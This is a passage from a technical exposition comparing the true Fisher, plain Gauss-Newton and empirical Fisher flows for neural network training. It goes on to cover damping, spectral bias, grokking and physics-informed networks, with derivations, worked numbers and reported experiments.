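The first block follows from the definition of the Fisher matrix. If we draw a label from p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is the label's one-hot vector minus p. The average outer product of this difference with itself is the covariance matrix of the drawn label, which is H. The third block uses the training label instead of a drawn one. Kunstner and colleagues also obtain H by differentiating the loss twice with respect to the logits, which is why JᵀHJ is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix.

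The flow for each matrix solves JᵀMJ dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(p − y). If J has full row rank, Jᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero, so it cancels from both sides. Since J dθ/dt is the velocity of the logits, what remains is

M dz/dt = −(p − y)

This equation has a solution for all three choices of M, and the pseudo-inverse selects one.

### The true Fisher matrix moves probabilities in a straight line

H is singular, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, H can produce any vector whose entries sum to zero, and the entries of p − y do, so the equation still has a solution. H is also the matrix of derivatives of p with respect to z. The left side, H dz/dt, is therefore the velocity of the probabilities:

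dp/dt = −(p − y)

Every component of the error p − y shrinks as exp(−t). Buffelli and colleagues describe the generalised Gauss-Newton flow as Newton's method in function space, assuming full row rank and a strongly convex loss. Cross-entropy isn't strongly convex in the logits, but the argument above shows that the singular direction causes no problem.

An example that starts at q = 0.1 has q = 1 − 0.9 exp(−t), so its loss, −log q, falls from 2.30 to 0.40 at t = 1 and 0.006 at t = 5. Late in training, −log q is almost equal to 1 − q, so the loss decays as exp(−t), half the exponential rate at which squared loss decays.

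The loss again decays at rate 2 when the target gives every class a positive probability. In *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence*, Datar and Ay (2025) study the simplest such case, fitting a single distribution over finitely many outcomes. The natural gradient flow again moves the probabilities straight to the target. Near such a target the loss is approximately quadratic, so it decays as exp(−2t).

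Datar and Ay also compare this flow with ordinary gradient flow. Gradient flow on the logits always has a rate below 2, while gradient flow on the probabilities eventually has a rate above 2. In a simulation with three outcomes, the measured rates were 0.475 for the logits, 2.04 for the natural gradient and about 7 for the probabilities. As in the two-point regression, these continuous-time rates are of little use for comparing the methods, because rescaling the coordinates can make either ordinary flow arbitrarily fast or slow.

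Natural gradient descent again has the advantage in finite steps. Suppose the target probabilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89, and the logit of the last outcome is fixed at zero. The curvature of the loss at the target then has a condition number of about 9 in either set of coordinates, so gradient descent with the best step size removes about 36% of the loss per step. The condition number for natural gradient descent is 1.

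With one-hot labels, the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) must go to infinity for a perfect fit. Under the true Fisher matrix, they grow at a speed of 1/q. In a model that is linear in its weights, a full step from q = 0.1 adds 10 to the log-odds and takes q to 0.9996. Each further step adds only about 1, which cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.7. Under squared loss, the same model would fit the data exactly in one step. When q starts at 0.001, the first step would add 1,000 to the log-odds, which is risky in a real network because the linear approximation is unlikely to hold over such a distance.

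### Plain Gauss-Newton follows a 1/t law

When M is the identity, the logits obey dz/dt = −(p − y). This is gradient flow applied directly to the logits, so the loss ℓ of each example falls at the rate of its squared logit gradient:

dℓ/dt = −‖p − y‖²

Late in training, ‖p − y‖² is between ℓ² and 2ℓ², depending on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. A loss that falls at a rate proportional to its own square decays as 1/t, so halving a small loss requires doubling the training time so far. With the true Fisher matrix, halving the loss takes another 0.69 units of time at any stage.

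Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a bound for a different update with the same loss rate, so the bound also covers plain Gauss-Newton. Since ‖p − y‖² is at least (1 − q)², the probability of the correct class satisfies dq/dt ≥ q(1 − q)². Integrating this from the start gives

1/(1 − q) + log(q/(1 − q)) ≥ t + C₀

where C₀ is the value of the left side at t = 0. Replacing log x by the larger number x simplifies this to q > 1 − 2/(t + C₀ + 1), once t is large enough for the last bracket to be positive. For a start at q = 0.1, C₀ is −1.09, and the bound guarantees a loss below 0.021 at t = 100. With ten classes and equal starting logits, the actual loss is 0.0095.

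Wu and colleagues also prove exponential decay, as exp(−2mt), for losses whose curvature in the model's outputs is at least m > 0. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, because H shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. Label smoothing removes this problem by replacing the one-hot label with slightly softer targets. Plain Gauss-Newton then converges exponentially, but its rates near the optimum are the eigenvalues of H there. If the correct class has a target of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, the error between the correct class and the rest decays at rate 0.091, and the differences among the wrong classes decay at rate 0.01. Under the true Fisher matrix, both decay at rate 1.

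### The empirical Fisher gives a straight line that ends in a blow-up

For the third matrix, the equation reads

(p − y) [(p − y) · dz/dt] = −(p − y)

The number in square brackets must be −1. By the chain rule, it equals dℓ/dt, so every example's loss falls by one unit per unit of time, however well the model classifies that example. Wu and colleagues derive the same property from the matrix G, whose rows are the gradients of the individual losses. Their derivation requires only that these n gradients be linearly independent, which is a weaker condition than requiring all nc rows of J to be linearly independent.

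An example that starts with a loss of 2.30 has a loss of 1.30 at t = 1 and 0.30 at t = 2, and would reach zero at t = 2.30. But zero cross-entropy requires infinite logits, so the weights go to infinity as t approaches 2.30. The flow for the whole dataset ends when the first example reaches zero loss. If one example starts at 0.01 and another at 2.30, the flow ends at t = 0.01, when the second loss is still 2.29.

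The table compares the three laws for an example with ten classes and equal starting logits.

| Time | Loss, true Fisher | Loss, plain Gauss-Newton | Loss, empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.33 | Flow ended at 2.30 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0095 | Flow ended at 2.30 |

The speed of the log-odds shows which examples each method emphasizes most. For the same ten-class example, this speed is 1/q under the true Fisher matrix, (10/9)(1 − q) under plain Gauss-Newton, and 1/(1 − q) under the empirical Fisher.

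| Probability of the correct class | True Fisher | Plain Gauss-Newton | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 100 |

Natural gradient descent moves badly classified examples fastest with the true Fisher matrix and well-classified examples fastest with the empirical Fisher matrix. The two versions give the same speed at q = 0.5.

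### The same straight line for squared loss

The same derivation, with the residual e_i in place of p − y, explains the straight line in Martens's one-weight example. Each ½e_i² falls by one unit per unit of time, so the prediction moves at a speed of 1/|e_i|, which grows without limit as the prediction nears its target.

The two-point regression, whose weights start at zero, shows how this affects finite steps. Its first prediction is too high by 1, and the second is already right. The second example therefore has a zero gradient, and the pseudo-inverse leaves it out. A step with η = 0.01 corrects the first prediction by 0.01 but moves the second 0.0098 below its target. The second example now has a nonzero gradient, so the next step includes it. Because its residual is tiny, that step raises its prediction by 0.01/0.0098 = 1.02, to 1.01 above its target. The total loss is then 0.99, about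 twice its starting value of 0.5, although η is small and the model is linear.

Wu and colleagues found the same behaviour in a plot of a regression with two weights and two data points. The model fits the first data point along one line in weight space and the second along another. The empirical Fisher update is attracted to these lines and oscillates along them, while the natural gradient moves toward their intersection.

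### Kunstner's objections

The straight-line law requires at least as many weights as examples, but the empirical Fisher also causes problems when there are fewer weights. Kunstner and colleagues fitted a line to 1,000 noisy points and plotted the update direction at each setting of the two weights. The natural gradient adapted to the curvature of the loss, while the empirical Fisher distorted the directions and gave worse updates than gradient descent.

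For squared loss, the empirical Fisher is the sum of e_i² g_i g_iᵀ, where g_i is again row i of J. Doubling all the residuals e_i doubles the gradient and quadruples this matrix, so the step becomes half as long when it should become twice as long. A run that starts far from the optimum therefore progresses slowly, and a step size large enough to fix this causes oscillations near the optimum. The best step size thus depends on the starting point.

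Kunstner and colleagues also compared the methods on small regression and classification datasets, choosing the step size and damping by grid search. On the Boston housing data, the empirical Fisher update sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. On a breast cancer dataset, its direction was right but its step length led to poor performance. On the a1a dataset, it worked well. The logistic regressions started in conditions that favoured the empirical Fisher, because all weights were zero, which makes every predicted probability 0.5 and the empirical Fisher equal to the true Fisher.

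Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher matrix only if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Defenders of the empirical Fisher argue that this happens when the model fits the data well, but a network that fits every training example has too little data for its capacity. With squared loss, its empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true Fisher matrix does not.

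### Reweighting the empirical Fisher

The problem comes from the equal loss reduction, so one remedy is to change how much each example contributes to the matrix. If we multiply an example's block by a positive weight w, the equation in square brackets becomes dℓ/dt = −1/w, so the choice of w determines the loss curve.

Wu and colleagues choose w = 1/‖p − y‖², which gives the same loss rate as plain Gauss-Newton. Their "improved empirical Fisher" requires only the gradients that ordinary training computes and the length of each logit gradient. For models with a single output, it is identical to Gauss-Newton. For classifiers, it removes the blow-up, but in the ideal setting the loss falls as 1/t rather than exponentially.

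To match the loss rate of the true Fisher matrix, (1 − q)/q, the weight must be q/(1 − q). This weight appears in a method that Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, reached from a different direction. They write the loss as a function of a single number, the margin between the correct class and all the others combined, and use it to split H exactly into two terms:

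H = (q/(1 − q)) (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ + R

R is (1 − q) times the covariance among the wrong classes, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Korbit and Zanon drop R and keep the first term, which is the empirical Fisher block with the weight above. With full row rank and continuous time, each example's loss therefore follows the same exponential curve as under the full matrix. The two methods can differ only in how they split the remaining probability among the wrong classes. With two classes, R is zero and the methods are identical.

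The reduced method solves a smaller linear system, with one row per example instead of one per logit. Both methods use a few iterations of conjugate gradient, and at 4,096 classes the reduced one was 2.85 times as fast per update. Korbit and Zanon then trained only the last layer of an image classifier on Cars196, a dataset with 196 types of car. The reduced method reached 44.4% test accuracy and the full one 44.3%, although R made up 41% of the trace of the full matrix at the end of training. The reduced method reached 44% after 3.5 seconds and the full one after 4.4 seconds.

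They also trained a complete network, ResNet-20, on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. After 200 passes through the data, test accuracy was 67.1% with the reduced method, 66.8% with the full method and 68.2% with SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD was also faster. These runs used mini-batches, a damping constant of 1 and at most five solver iterations, so they compare practical versions of the methods and don't test the exponential law.

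### Tests on T5 and a vision transformer

Wu and colleagues tested the improved empirical Fisher on 15 fine-tuning tasks. For 14 of them, they adapted T5-base, a language model with 223 million weights, to seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, using both prompt tuning and LoRA. These methods train only a small number of weights, which matters because storing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory. Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors placed in front of the input, with 15,360 weights in total. LoRA trains small matrices added to the frozen ones, here with 884,736 weights. For the last task, they adapted a vision transformer, an image model, to CIFAR-100 with LoRA.

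They compared the method with the ordinary empirical Fisher and with a "sampled Fisher", which draws one label per example from the model. They also ran SGD and a tuned standard optimiser (Adafactor for prompt tuning, AdamW for LoRA). All runs used a batch size of 32, and the three Fisher methods used almost no damping. The empirical and sampled Fisher needed a schedule that fixed the length of the first step and then shortened the steps to zero. The table gives average test scores.

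| Task | Standard optimiser | SGD | Empirical Fisher | Sampled Fisher | Improved empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, prompt tuning | 77.1 | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| GLUE, LoRA | 80.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 93.9 | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The improved method had the best test score on 10 of the 15 tasks and the lowest final training loss on most of them. It beat Adafactor on six of the seven prompt-tuning tasks but only tied with AdamW on LoRA, winning four of the eight tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that LoRA, with far more trainable weights, relies more on momentum and regularisation, which their method lacks.

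They also measured how close each update was to the true natural gradient. For each update direction, they calculated the largest loss reduction possible under a quadratic model whose curvature is the true Fisher matrix. The natural gradient maximises this reduction. Calculating it requires only products of the Fisher matrix with vectors, so the measurement works for large models. At most stages of training, the empirical Fisher update scored worse than the plain gradient. It got worse as the gap between the longest and shortest gradients in a batch widened during training, which the equal-reduction argument predicts. The improved version scored best except near the start of training.

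Careful damping could make the other two methods work. With the best damping, the sampled Fisher did about as well as the improved method, and the empirical Fisher could beat the plain gradient. But the best damping value varied greatly between tasks and during training, while the improved method worked with any value near zero.

### Which version common optimisers use

The original K-FAC uses the true Fisher matrix, estimated by sampling a label from the model, but many later implementations use the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues consider this switch unnecessary, since sampling one label takes no more computation than using the training label. Wu and colleagues estimate that the sampled version takes nearly twice as much computation as the empirical one. The estimates differ because training already computes the gradients for the true labels, while sampled labels need a second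 backward pass. A single sampled label also gives a poor estimate of the true Fisher late in training. If the model gives the training label probability q = 0.99, the sample matches that label 99% of the time, and the matrix has the same faults as the empirical Fisher.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Its designers described this average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the average uses the training labels, which makes it an empirical Fisher, and that the square root takes the update further from the natural gradient. The root does keep steps from growing as the gradient shrinks. Adam may succeed for a different reason. The empirical Fisher also measures how much the gradient varies between examples, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest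 that dividing by it shortens steps in noisy directions, which helps when training uses mini-batches.

Hessian-free methods, such as the full-matrix solver in Korbit and Zanon's comparison, use JᵀHJ itself.

### Wide classifiers and the tangent kernel

The exponential law for probabilities assumes that J keeps full row rank. The lazy-regime proof of Zhang and colleagues doesn't guarantee this here, because the curvature of cross-entropy has no positive lower bound. With one-hot labels, the logits must grow without bound for the loss to approach zero, so the weights eventually leave any ball around their starting values. Under the true Fisher matrix this happens slowly, since a loss of 10⁻⁶ requires log-odds of only 13.8.

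Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, show two ways to keep a wide classifier in the lazy regime under ordinary gradient flow. One is to penalize the distance from the starting weights θ₀ with a term ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² added to the loss, which works even with one-hot labels. The other is to use targets that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does. In both cases the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training, with an error that falls as 1/√m in the width m, up to logarithmic factors. Without the penalty, this holds for the logits up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

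Earlier work found that the kernel of a network with a softmax output changes during training even when the network is very wide. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating the softmax as part of the loss, which also makes the Fisher matrix equal to the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix.

The two remedies have different effects on the final fit. With the penalty, a very wide network comes to rest where

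K(p − y) = −β(z − z₀)

where z₀ holds the starting logits of all the training examples. The probabilities stop short of the labels, by an amount that grows with β and with the distance the logits have moved. With smoothed labels and no penalty, the network can match its targets exactly at finite logits.

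## Fitting a signal that contains many frequencies

A network trained on a curve with both slow and fast variation usually fits the slow part first. Natural gradient descent should remove this difference, because it makes every component of the error decay at the same rate. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a sum of sine waves and works out what happens when the method's matrix inverse is not exact.

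### Why gradient descent learns slow variation first

Under gradient flow, the component of the residual along an eigenvector of K decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue λ. For an eigenvector u of length 1,

λ = uᵀJ Jᵀu = ‖Jᵀu‖²

so λ is the squared length of the gradient that an error of shape u produces. Any weight change affects the predictions at two neighbouring inputs in almost the same way, so the corresponding rows of J are almost equal. If the error has the same sign at both inputs, the two rows add up in Jᵀu. If the sign alternates, they nearly cancel, which leaves a small gradient and a small λ. In the two-point regression, this is why errors of the same sign have the eigenvalue 2 and errors of opposite sign have 0.02.

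The link with frequency is exact when the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle. Each entry of K then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. Take the very wide two-layer ReLU network from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. With many inputs, a wave with two cycles around the circle has the eigenvalue 0.056n and a wave with ten cycles has 0.00104n, so gradient flow needs 54 times as long to remove the faster wave. (Waves with three, five or seven cycles have an eigenvalue of zero, because this network has no biases and cannot produce them.)

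Researchers call this pattern spectral bias. It helps keep a network from fitting noise, but it is a problem when fine detail matters. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (Ou and Zhuang, 2025) reduces the bias by changing the architecture of networks that store an image as a function of pixel coordinates. One such change feeds the network sines and cosines of the coordinates, which makes neighbouring inputs less alike and the eigenvalues of K more even. Natural gradient descent leaves K unchanged and evens out the convergence rates instead.

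### Damping and cut-off

In practice, the inverse usually includes damping, a constant μ added to the diagonal:

dθ/dt = −(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀe

This is the Levenberg-Marquardt method in the limit of small steps. Its rates follow in the same way as for the exact inverse, except that the damped inverse divides by σ² + μ instead of σ², where σ is a singular value of J. Since λ = σ², each component decays at the rate

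λ/(λ + μ)

If λ is much larger than μ, the rate is close to 1. If λ is much smaller than μ, the rate is close to λ/μ, which is the gradient flow rate sped up by a constant factor. Spectral bias therefore persists only among components whose λ is below μ.

A cut-off ε sets the small eigenvalues to zero when forming the pseudo-inverse and leaves the large ones unchanged, so the rate is 1 if λ is above ε and 0 otherwise. The table applies these rules to the two-point regression, where the loss starts at 0.5.

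| Flow | Rate for λ = 2 | Rate for λ = 0.02 | Loss at t = 1 | Loss at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2 | 0.02 | 0.245 | 0.205 |
| Damped, μ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.282 | 0.170 |
| Damped, μ = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.0017 |
| Cut-off, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.250 |
| Exact inverse | 1 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.00002 |

With μ = 0.02, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates falls from 100 to about 2. Jiang and colleagues note that this holds whenever μ equals the smallest eigenvalue. The damped loss no longer follows a single exponential. Late in training, only the slow component remains, and the loss decays as exp(−t) instead of exp(−2t).

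Damping changes how fast the components reach their targets but not where they end up, because every rate stays positive. For linear models with more weights than data points, *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) shows that training from zero weights with the damped inverse or the pseudo-inverse reaches the same solution as gradient descent, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. A cut-off does change the end point, because it leaves part of the error in place while K stays constant.

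### Why exact inversion is unsafe

Rounding errors can move the weights in directions where they should not move at all. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is around 1, its computed eigenvalues contain errors of around 10⁻⁷. An eigenvalue that should be exactly zero may come out as 10⁻⁷, and the pseudo-inverse turns it into 10⁷. If the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector also has a rounding error of 10⁻⁷, the step moves the weights by about 1 in that direction.

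Even with perfect arithmetic, the exact method can also move the weights too far. To remove an error of length 1 along a singular direction, it must move them by 1/σ, which is 1,000 if λ is 10⁻⁶. A real network is not close to linear over such a distance. With damping, the distance is σ/(σ² + μ). Its maximum is 1/(2√μ), at σ = √μ, so μ = 0.0001 limits the movement to 50 however small σ is.

Jiang and colleagues found that undamped Gauss-Newton could be unstable at a fixed learning rate. They computed the pseudo-inverse only for their simplest models and used damping for the rest. In their MNIST experiment, small damping worked best but could be unstable from the start, so they gradually lowered the damping μ from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the first 500 steps.

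### Damping that follows the smallest eigenvalue

Cayci proves how fast the damped flow converges in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*, for models with more weights than data points. The method there divides by a mixture of JᵀJ and the identity, (1 − ρ)JᵀJ + ρI. This is the damped matrix with μ = ρ/(1 − ρ), multiplied by 1 − ρ, so all the rates are 1 + μ times those above. Let λ_min be a value that the eigenvalues of K never fall below during training. If μ is at most λ_min and the network is wide enough or its output scale large enough, then

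L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2(1 + μ)λ_min t/(λ_min + μ))

Choosing μ = λ_min gives a bound of exp(−(1 + λ_min)t), so the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−t) however small λ_min is. In the two-point regression, μ = λ_min = 0.02 and the bound is exp(−1.02t).

Because K changes during training, Cayci also analyses a schedule that sets μ to a constant a times the current smallest eigenvalue of K. The bound becomes exp(−2(1 + aλ_min)t/(1 + a)). A smaller a brings the decay rate closer to the ideal value of 2, but Cayci warns that a very small a can make the computation unstable. Arbel and colleagues earlier used the same kind of schedule for networks with one hidden layer and obtained a rate of 2/(1 + a) for squared loss.

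Since rates in continuous time depend on the unit of time, Cayci also proves a version for finite steps with constant damping. With squared loss, a wide enough network and a suitable learning rate, each step removes at least 1/24 of the loss. At that guaranteed rate, reducing the loss a hundredfold takes 109 steps, regardless of the smallest eigenvalue.

The schedule preserves the convergence rate but does not protect against numerical errors. As K approaches a singular matrix, μ shrinks along with the smallest eigenvalue, so the damping is weakest where rounding errors and long steps do the most harm. For this reason, Arbel and colleagues never let μ fall below 10⁻⁷, but with that minimum the guarantee no longer holds for eigenvalues far below 10⁻⁷. They also note that computing the smallest eigenvalue at every step is difficult in practice.

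### Three sine waves

To observe the rates directly, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to fit

u(x) = ⅓ sin(3πx − 1) + ⅔ sin(5πx − 2) + sin(7πx − 3)

on 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The fastest wave has the largest amplitude, so a method with strong spectral bias leaves most of the signal until last. The network has one hidden layer of 80 tanh units and 241 weights including biases, which is enough for J to have full row rank on paper. Every step used all 100 points and a learning rate of 0.01.

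They compared plain gradient descent, damped Gauss-Newton with μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, and Gauss-Newton with a cut-off. After each step they took the Fourier transform of the error, which splits it into waves that complete a whole number of cycles on the interval, and plotted the sizes of the first ten. The three sines complete 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cycles, so each contributes to several of these frequencies.

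With an exact inverse, every component should shrink by 1% per step and fall a hundredfold in 459 steps. The Gauss-Newton errors did fall exponentially, at almost the same rate for all ten frequencies. Gradient descent reduced the errors at very different rates. The damped runs were between the two, and the run with μ = 0.1 was closer to Gauss-Newton than the run with μ = 0.5.

Whether the curves are parallel is a clear test of Gauss-Newton, because if the error along every eigenvector of K decays at the same rate, any mixture of these errors does too. The damped runs are harder to interpret. The formula λ/(λ + μ) applies to eigenvectors of K, which on an interval are not exactly the Fourier waves, so each plotted curve mixes several exponentials.

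The equal decay eventually stopped. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network leaving the lazy regime and entering what they call the rich regime, in which the hidden units learn new features. That can't be the whole explanation, because a changing J does not slow the exact flow as long as J keeps full row rank, and a learning rate of 0.01 keeps the steps short.

The cut-off is another likely cause. Neighbouring points on the grid are only 0.01 apart and tanh is smooth, so the rows of J are nearly dependent and many eigenvalues of K must be tiny. Once the error components with eigenvalues above ε have decayed, the remaining error lies mostly in directions that the cut-off excludes. The loss would then level out even in a perfectly lazy network. Repeating the run with a smaller ε in higher precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

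Jiang and colleagues also fitted a function of two variables with sudden jumps, whose high-frequency components shrink slowly as frequency rises. They used 1,600 points in batches of 400. The network now had 321 weights, too few for full row rank even on one batch, yet the error in the first ten frequencies again decayed evenly under Gauss-Newton. A small network can produce these slow waves, so the missing rank mainly affects finer detail that the plot doesn't show.

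In a third test, the network had to solve Poisson's equation on a square, for solutions with one, two or three half-waves in each direction. Gradient descent and Adam reduced the loss quickly at first, but the damped method with μ = 0.1 did better than either as the frequency rose, and its loss fell at a similar speed for all three solutions. The methods were not compared at equal step sizes, since the learning rate was 0.001 for gradient descent, 0.01 for Adam and 0.1 for the damped method.

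### Shorter delays before generalisation

Some networks fit their training data early but begin to predict new data correctly only much later, which is called grokking. The best-known examples are small arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features and learns useful new ones only after the training loss is already low. They expect a delay when the network starts in the lazy regime, the top eigenvectors of its initial kernel match the labels poorly, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

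Jiang and colleagues reasoned that spectral bias prolongs the lazy phase, because gradient descent spends most of that phase fitting components with small eigenvalues. A method without this bias should finish the phase sooner and shorten the delay. They tested the idea on four tasks.

- **Addition modulo 23.** A network with 100 hidden units trained on 90% of all pairs. Multiplying its output by a larger constant makes it lazier, and with gradient descent the delay grew with this constant. With the damped method, the accuracy curves looked similar at every scale, although each scale had its own value of μ.
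- **Polynomial regression.** The network had 500 hidden units and 450 training points in 100 dimensions. The delay again grew with the output scale under gradient descent but not under the damped method.
- **MNIST.** A network with 250 hidden units trained on 1,000 digit images, with squared loss and initial weights eight times their usual size. The damped method shortened the delay but reached a lower final test accuracy than first-order methods. When Jiang and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps and then switched to AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step) for 20,000, the accuracy recovered fully. Five further random seeds gave nearly the same curves.
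- **Addition modulo 97 on a transformer.** The model had two layers and about 400,000 weights, and trained with cross-entropy on half of all pairs. With damped generalised Gauss-Newton, validation accuracy rose earlier than with Adam but stalled at about 45%, while Adam reached 100%. Neither method used weight decay.

Switching optimisers did not help the transformer as it had helped on MNIST. After 3,000 Gauss-Newton steps, Adam needed about as many further iterations to generalise as it needs from scratch, and the validation loss rose sharply along the way. The MNIST recovery is also hard to interpret, because the switch to AdamW introduced weight decay of 0.1 as well as a first-order update.

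### Is the lazy regime the right explanation?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that grokking marks the passage from the lazy to the rich regime, and that Gauss-Newton generalises poorly because it stays near the lazy regime. The shorter delays fit the first claim but don't establish it, because slow directions can cause a delay even when the model learns no new features. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) gives an example with a linear classifier, which is lazy by construction. One of its two input features has variance 1 and the other has a tiny variance ε. Gradient descent soon classifies the training data perfectly using the first feature, but if the initial weight on the second feature is large, it takes a time of order 1/ε to classify the test data correctly. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which is natural gradient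 descent for this model, removes the delay.

Weight decay can also determine how long the delay lasts. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that a network with large initial weights and slight weight decay stays near a kernel solution for a long time, then switches abruptly to a different solution.

A faster optimiser can't shorten that wait, because the training loss is already close to zero and only weight decay moves the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the delay from how far the weights must shrink. For a transformer, it found delays of 960 steps for addition modulo 97 and 3,320 for multiplication.

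This happened in one of Jiang and colleagues' own tests. With cross-entropy and only 200 MNIST images, the training loss reached zero to machine precision. Test accuracy stayed at about 55%, then jumped to 75% as weight decay shrank the weights, at about the same time for every optimiser. But weight decay isn't necessary for grokking either, since their transformer generalised under Adam without it.

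A network can also leave the lazy regime before it generalises. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that the kernel moves far from its initial state well before test accuracy rises. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found a similar gap in networks trained on addition modulo 31. They periodically fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. This refitted layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did.

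The second claim, that Gauss-Newton stays lazy, depends on the initial weights. Arbel and colleagues found that their networks learned useful features from small initial weights, but with large ones both Gauss-Newton and gradient descent generalised no better than a model with fixed random features. In the best Gauss-Newton runs, the hidden features improved while the training loss hardly changed, and the output layer caught up only near the end. The large initial weights may therefore explain part of the lazy behaviour in the MNIST test.

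Damping may be another explanation for the transformer. As the model grows confident on its training data, H goes to zero and the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀHJ shrinks, but the damping μ stayed at 0.1. Once the matrix is small compared with μ, the update is close to plain gradient descent, and the gradient is vanishing too. Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it keeps moving the weights. The run also used batches of 512 and at most 150 conjugate gradient iterations per step, so it was far from exact natural gradient descent.

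Making progress equally fast in all directions need not harm generalisation. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob set all the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix to 1 before each step, and their two-layer networks reached high test accuracy on modular addition within a few epochs. They used weight decay, and in practice they return to ordinary gradient descent once the network generalises. Their method evens out the gradient of a single layer rather than the decay of the training errors, so it does not show what exact natural gradient descent would do. Jiang and colleagues did not run their transformer with weight decay. Doing so would show whether the 45% ceiling comes from the Gauss-Newton direction or from weights that have stopped moving.

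## Neural networks that solve differential equations

A neural network can also represent an unknown function that has to satisfy a differential equation. Take

−u″ = g for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where g is a known function and u″ is the second derivative of u. The solution describes, for example, the shape of a stretched string under the load g. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, puts a network u_θ in place of u. Training minimises the squared violation of the equation at n sample points, plus the squared violation of the boundary conditions:

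L = (1/2n) Σ (−u_θ″(x_i) − g(x_i))² + ½u_θ(0)² + ½u_θ(1)²

Automatic differentiation computes u_θ″, so training needs no examples of the solution. But Müller and Zeinhofer (2023) point out in *Achieving High Accuracy with PINNs via Energy Natural Gradient Descent* that common optimisers rarely bring the relative error (the size of u_θ − u divided by the size of u) below about 10⁻³. They trace this to the differential operator in the loss. Differentiating sin(kπx) twice multiplies its amplitude by k²π², and the loss squares this factor, so the curvature of the loss varies enormously between directions.

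### The equation's left side as the prediction

Schwencke and Furtlehner (2024), in *ANAGRAM*, treat a PINN as ordinary regression. The predictions are −u_θ″(x_i) at the sample points and u_θ at the boundary, and the targets are g(x_i) and zero. The Jacobian J then contains the weight derivatives of −u_θ″. For a single hidden unit u = a tanh(wx + b), the row for a point x has the entries

- for a: −w² tanh″(wx + b)
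- for b: −aw² tanh‴(wx + b)
- for w: −2aw tanh″(wx + b) − aw²x tanh‴(wx + b)

The matrix therefore depends on the third derivative of the activation function. A ReLU network can't solve this equation, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks.

With this J, the earlier theory applies unchanged, so under the four conditions the violation at every sample point decays as exp(−t). In practice, PINNs often have more sample points than weights, so J lacks full row rank and the loss can only fall to a level above zero.

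### Choosing a distance between functions

The regression view fixes the update, but it obscures the choice of how to measure the distance between two functions. The function u has a value at every x between 0 and 1, not just at n points, so it moves in an infinite-dimensional space. We can measure distance in this space by comparing the functions' values, their slopes, their second derivatives or some mixture of these.

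Müller and Zeinhofer (2024), in *Position*, recommend making this choice first and bringing in the network afterwards. Choose an inner product ⟨v, w⟩ between functions. The direction of steepest descent is then the function d for which −⟨d, v⟩ is the rate at which the loss changes in any direction v. A network cannot follow d exactly, since a small weight change w only changes u_θ by Σ w_i ∂_i u_θ, where ∂_i is the derivative with respect to weight i. The closest such change to d satisfies

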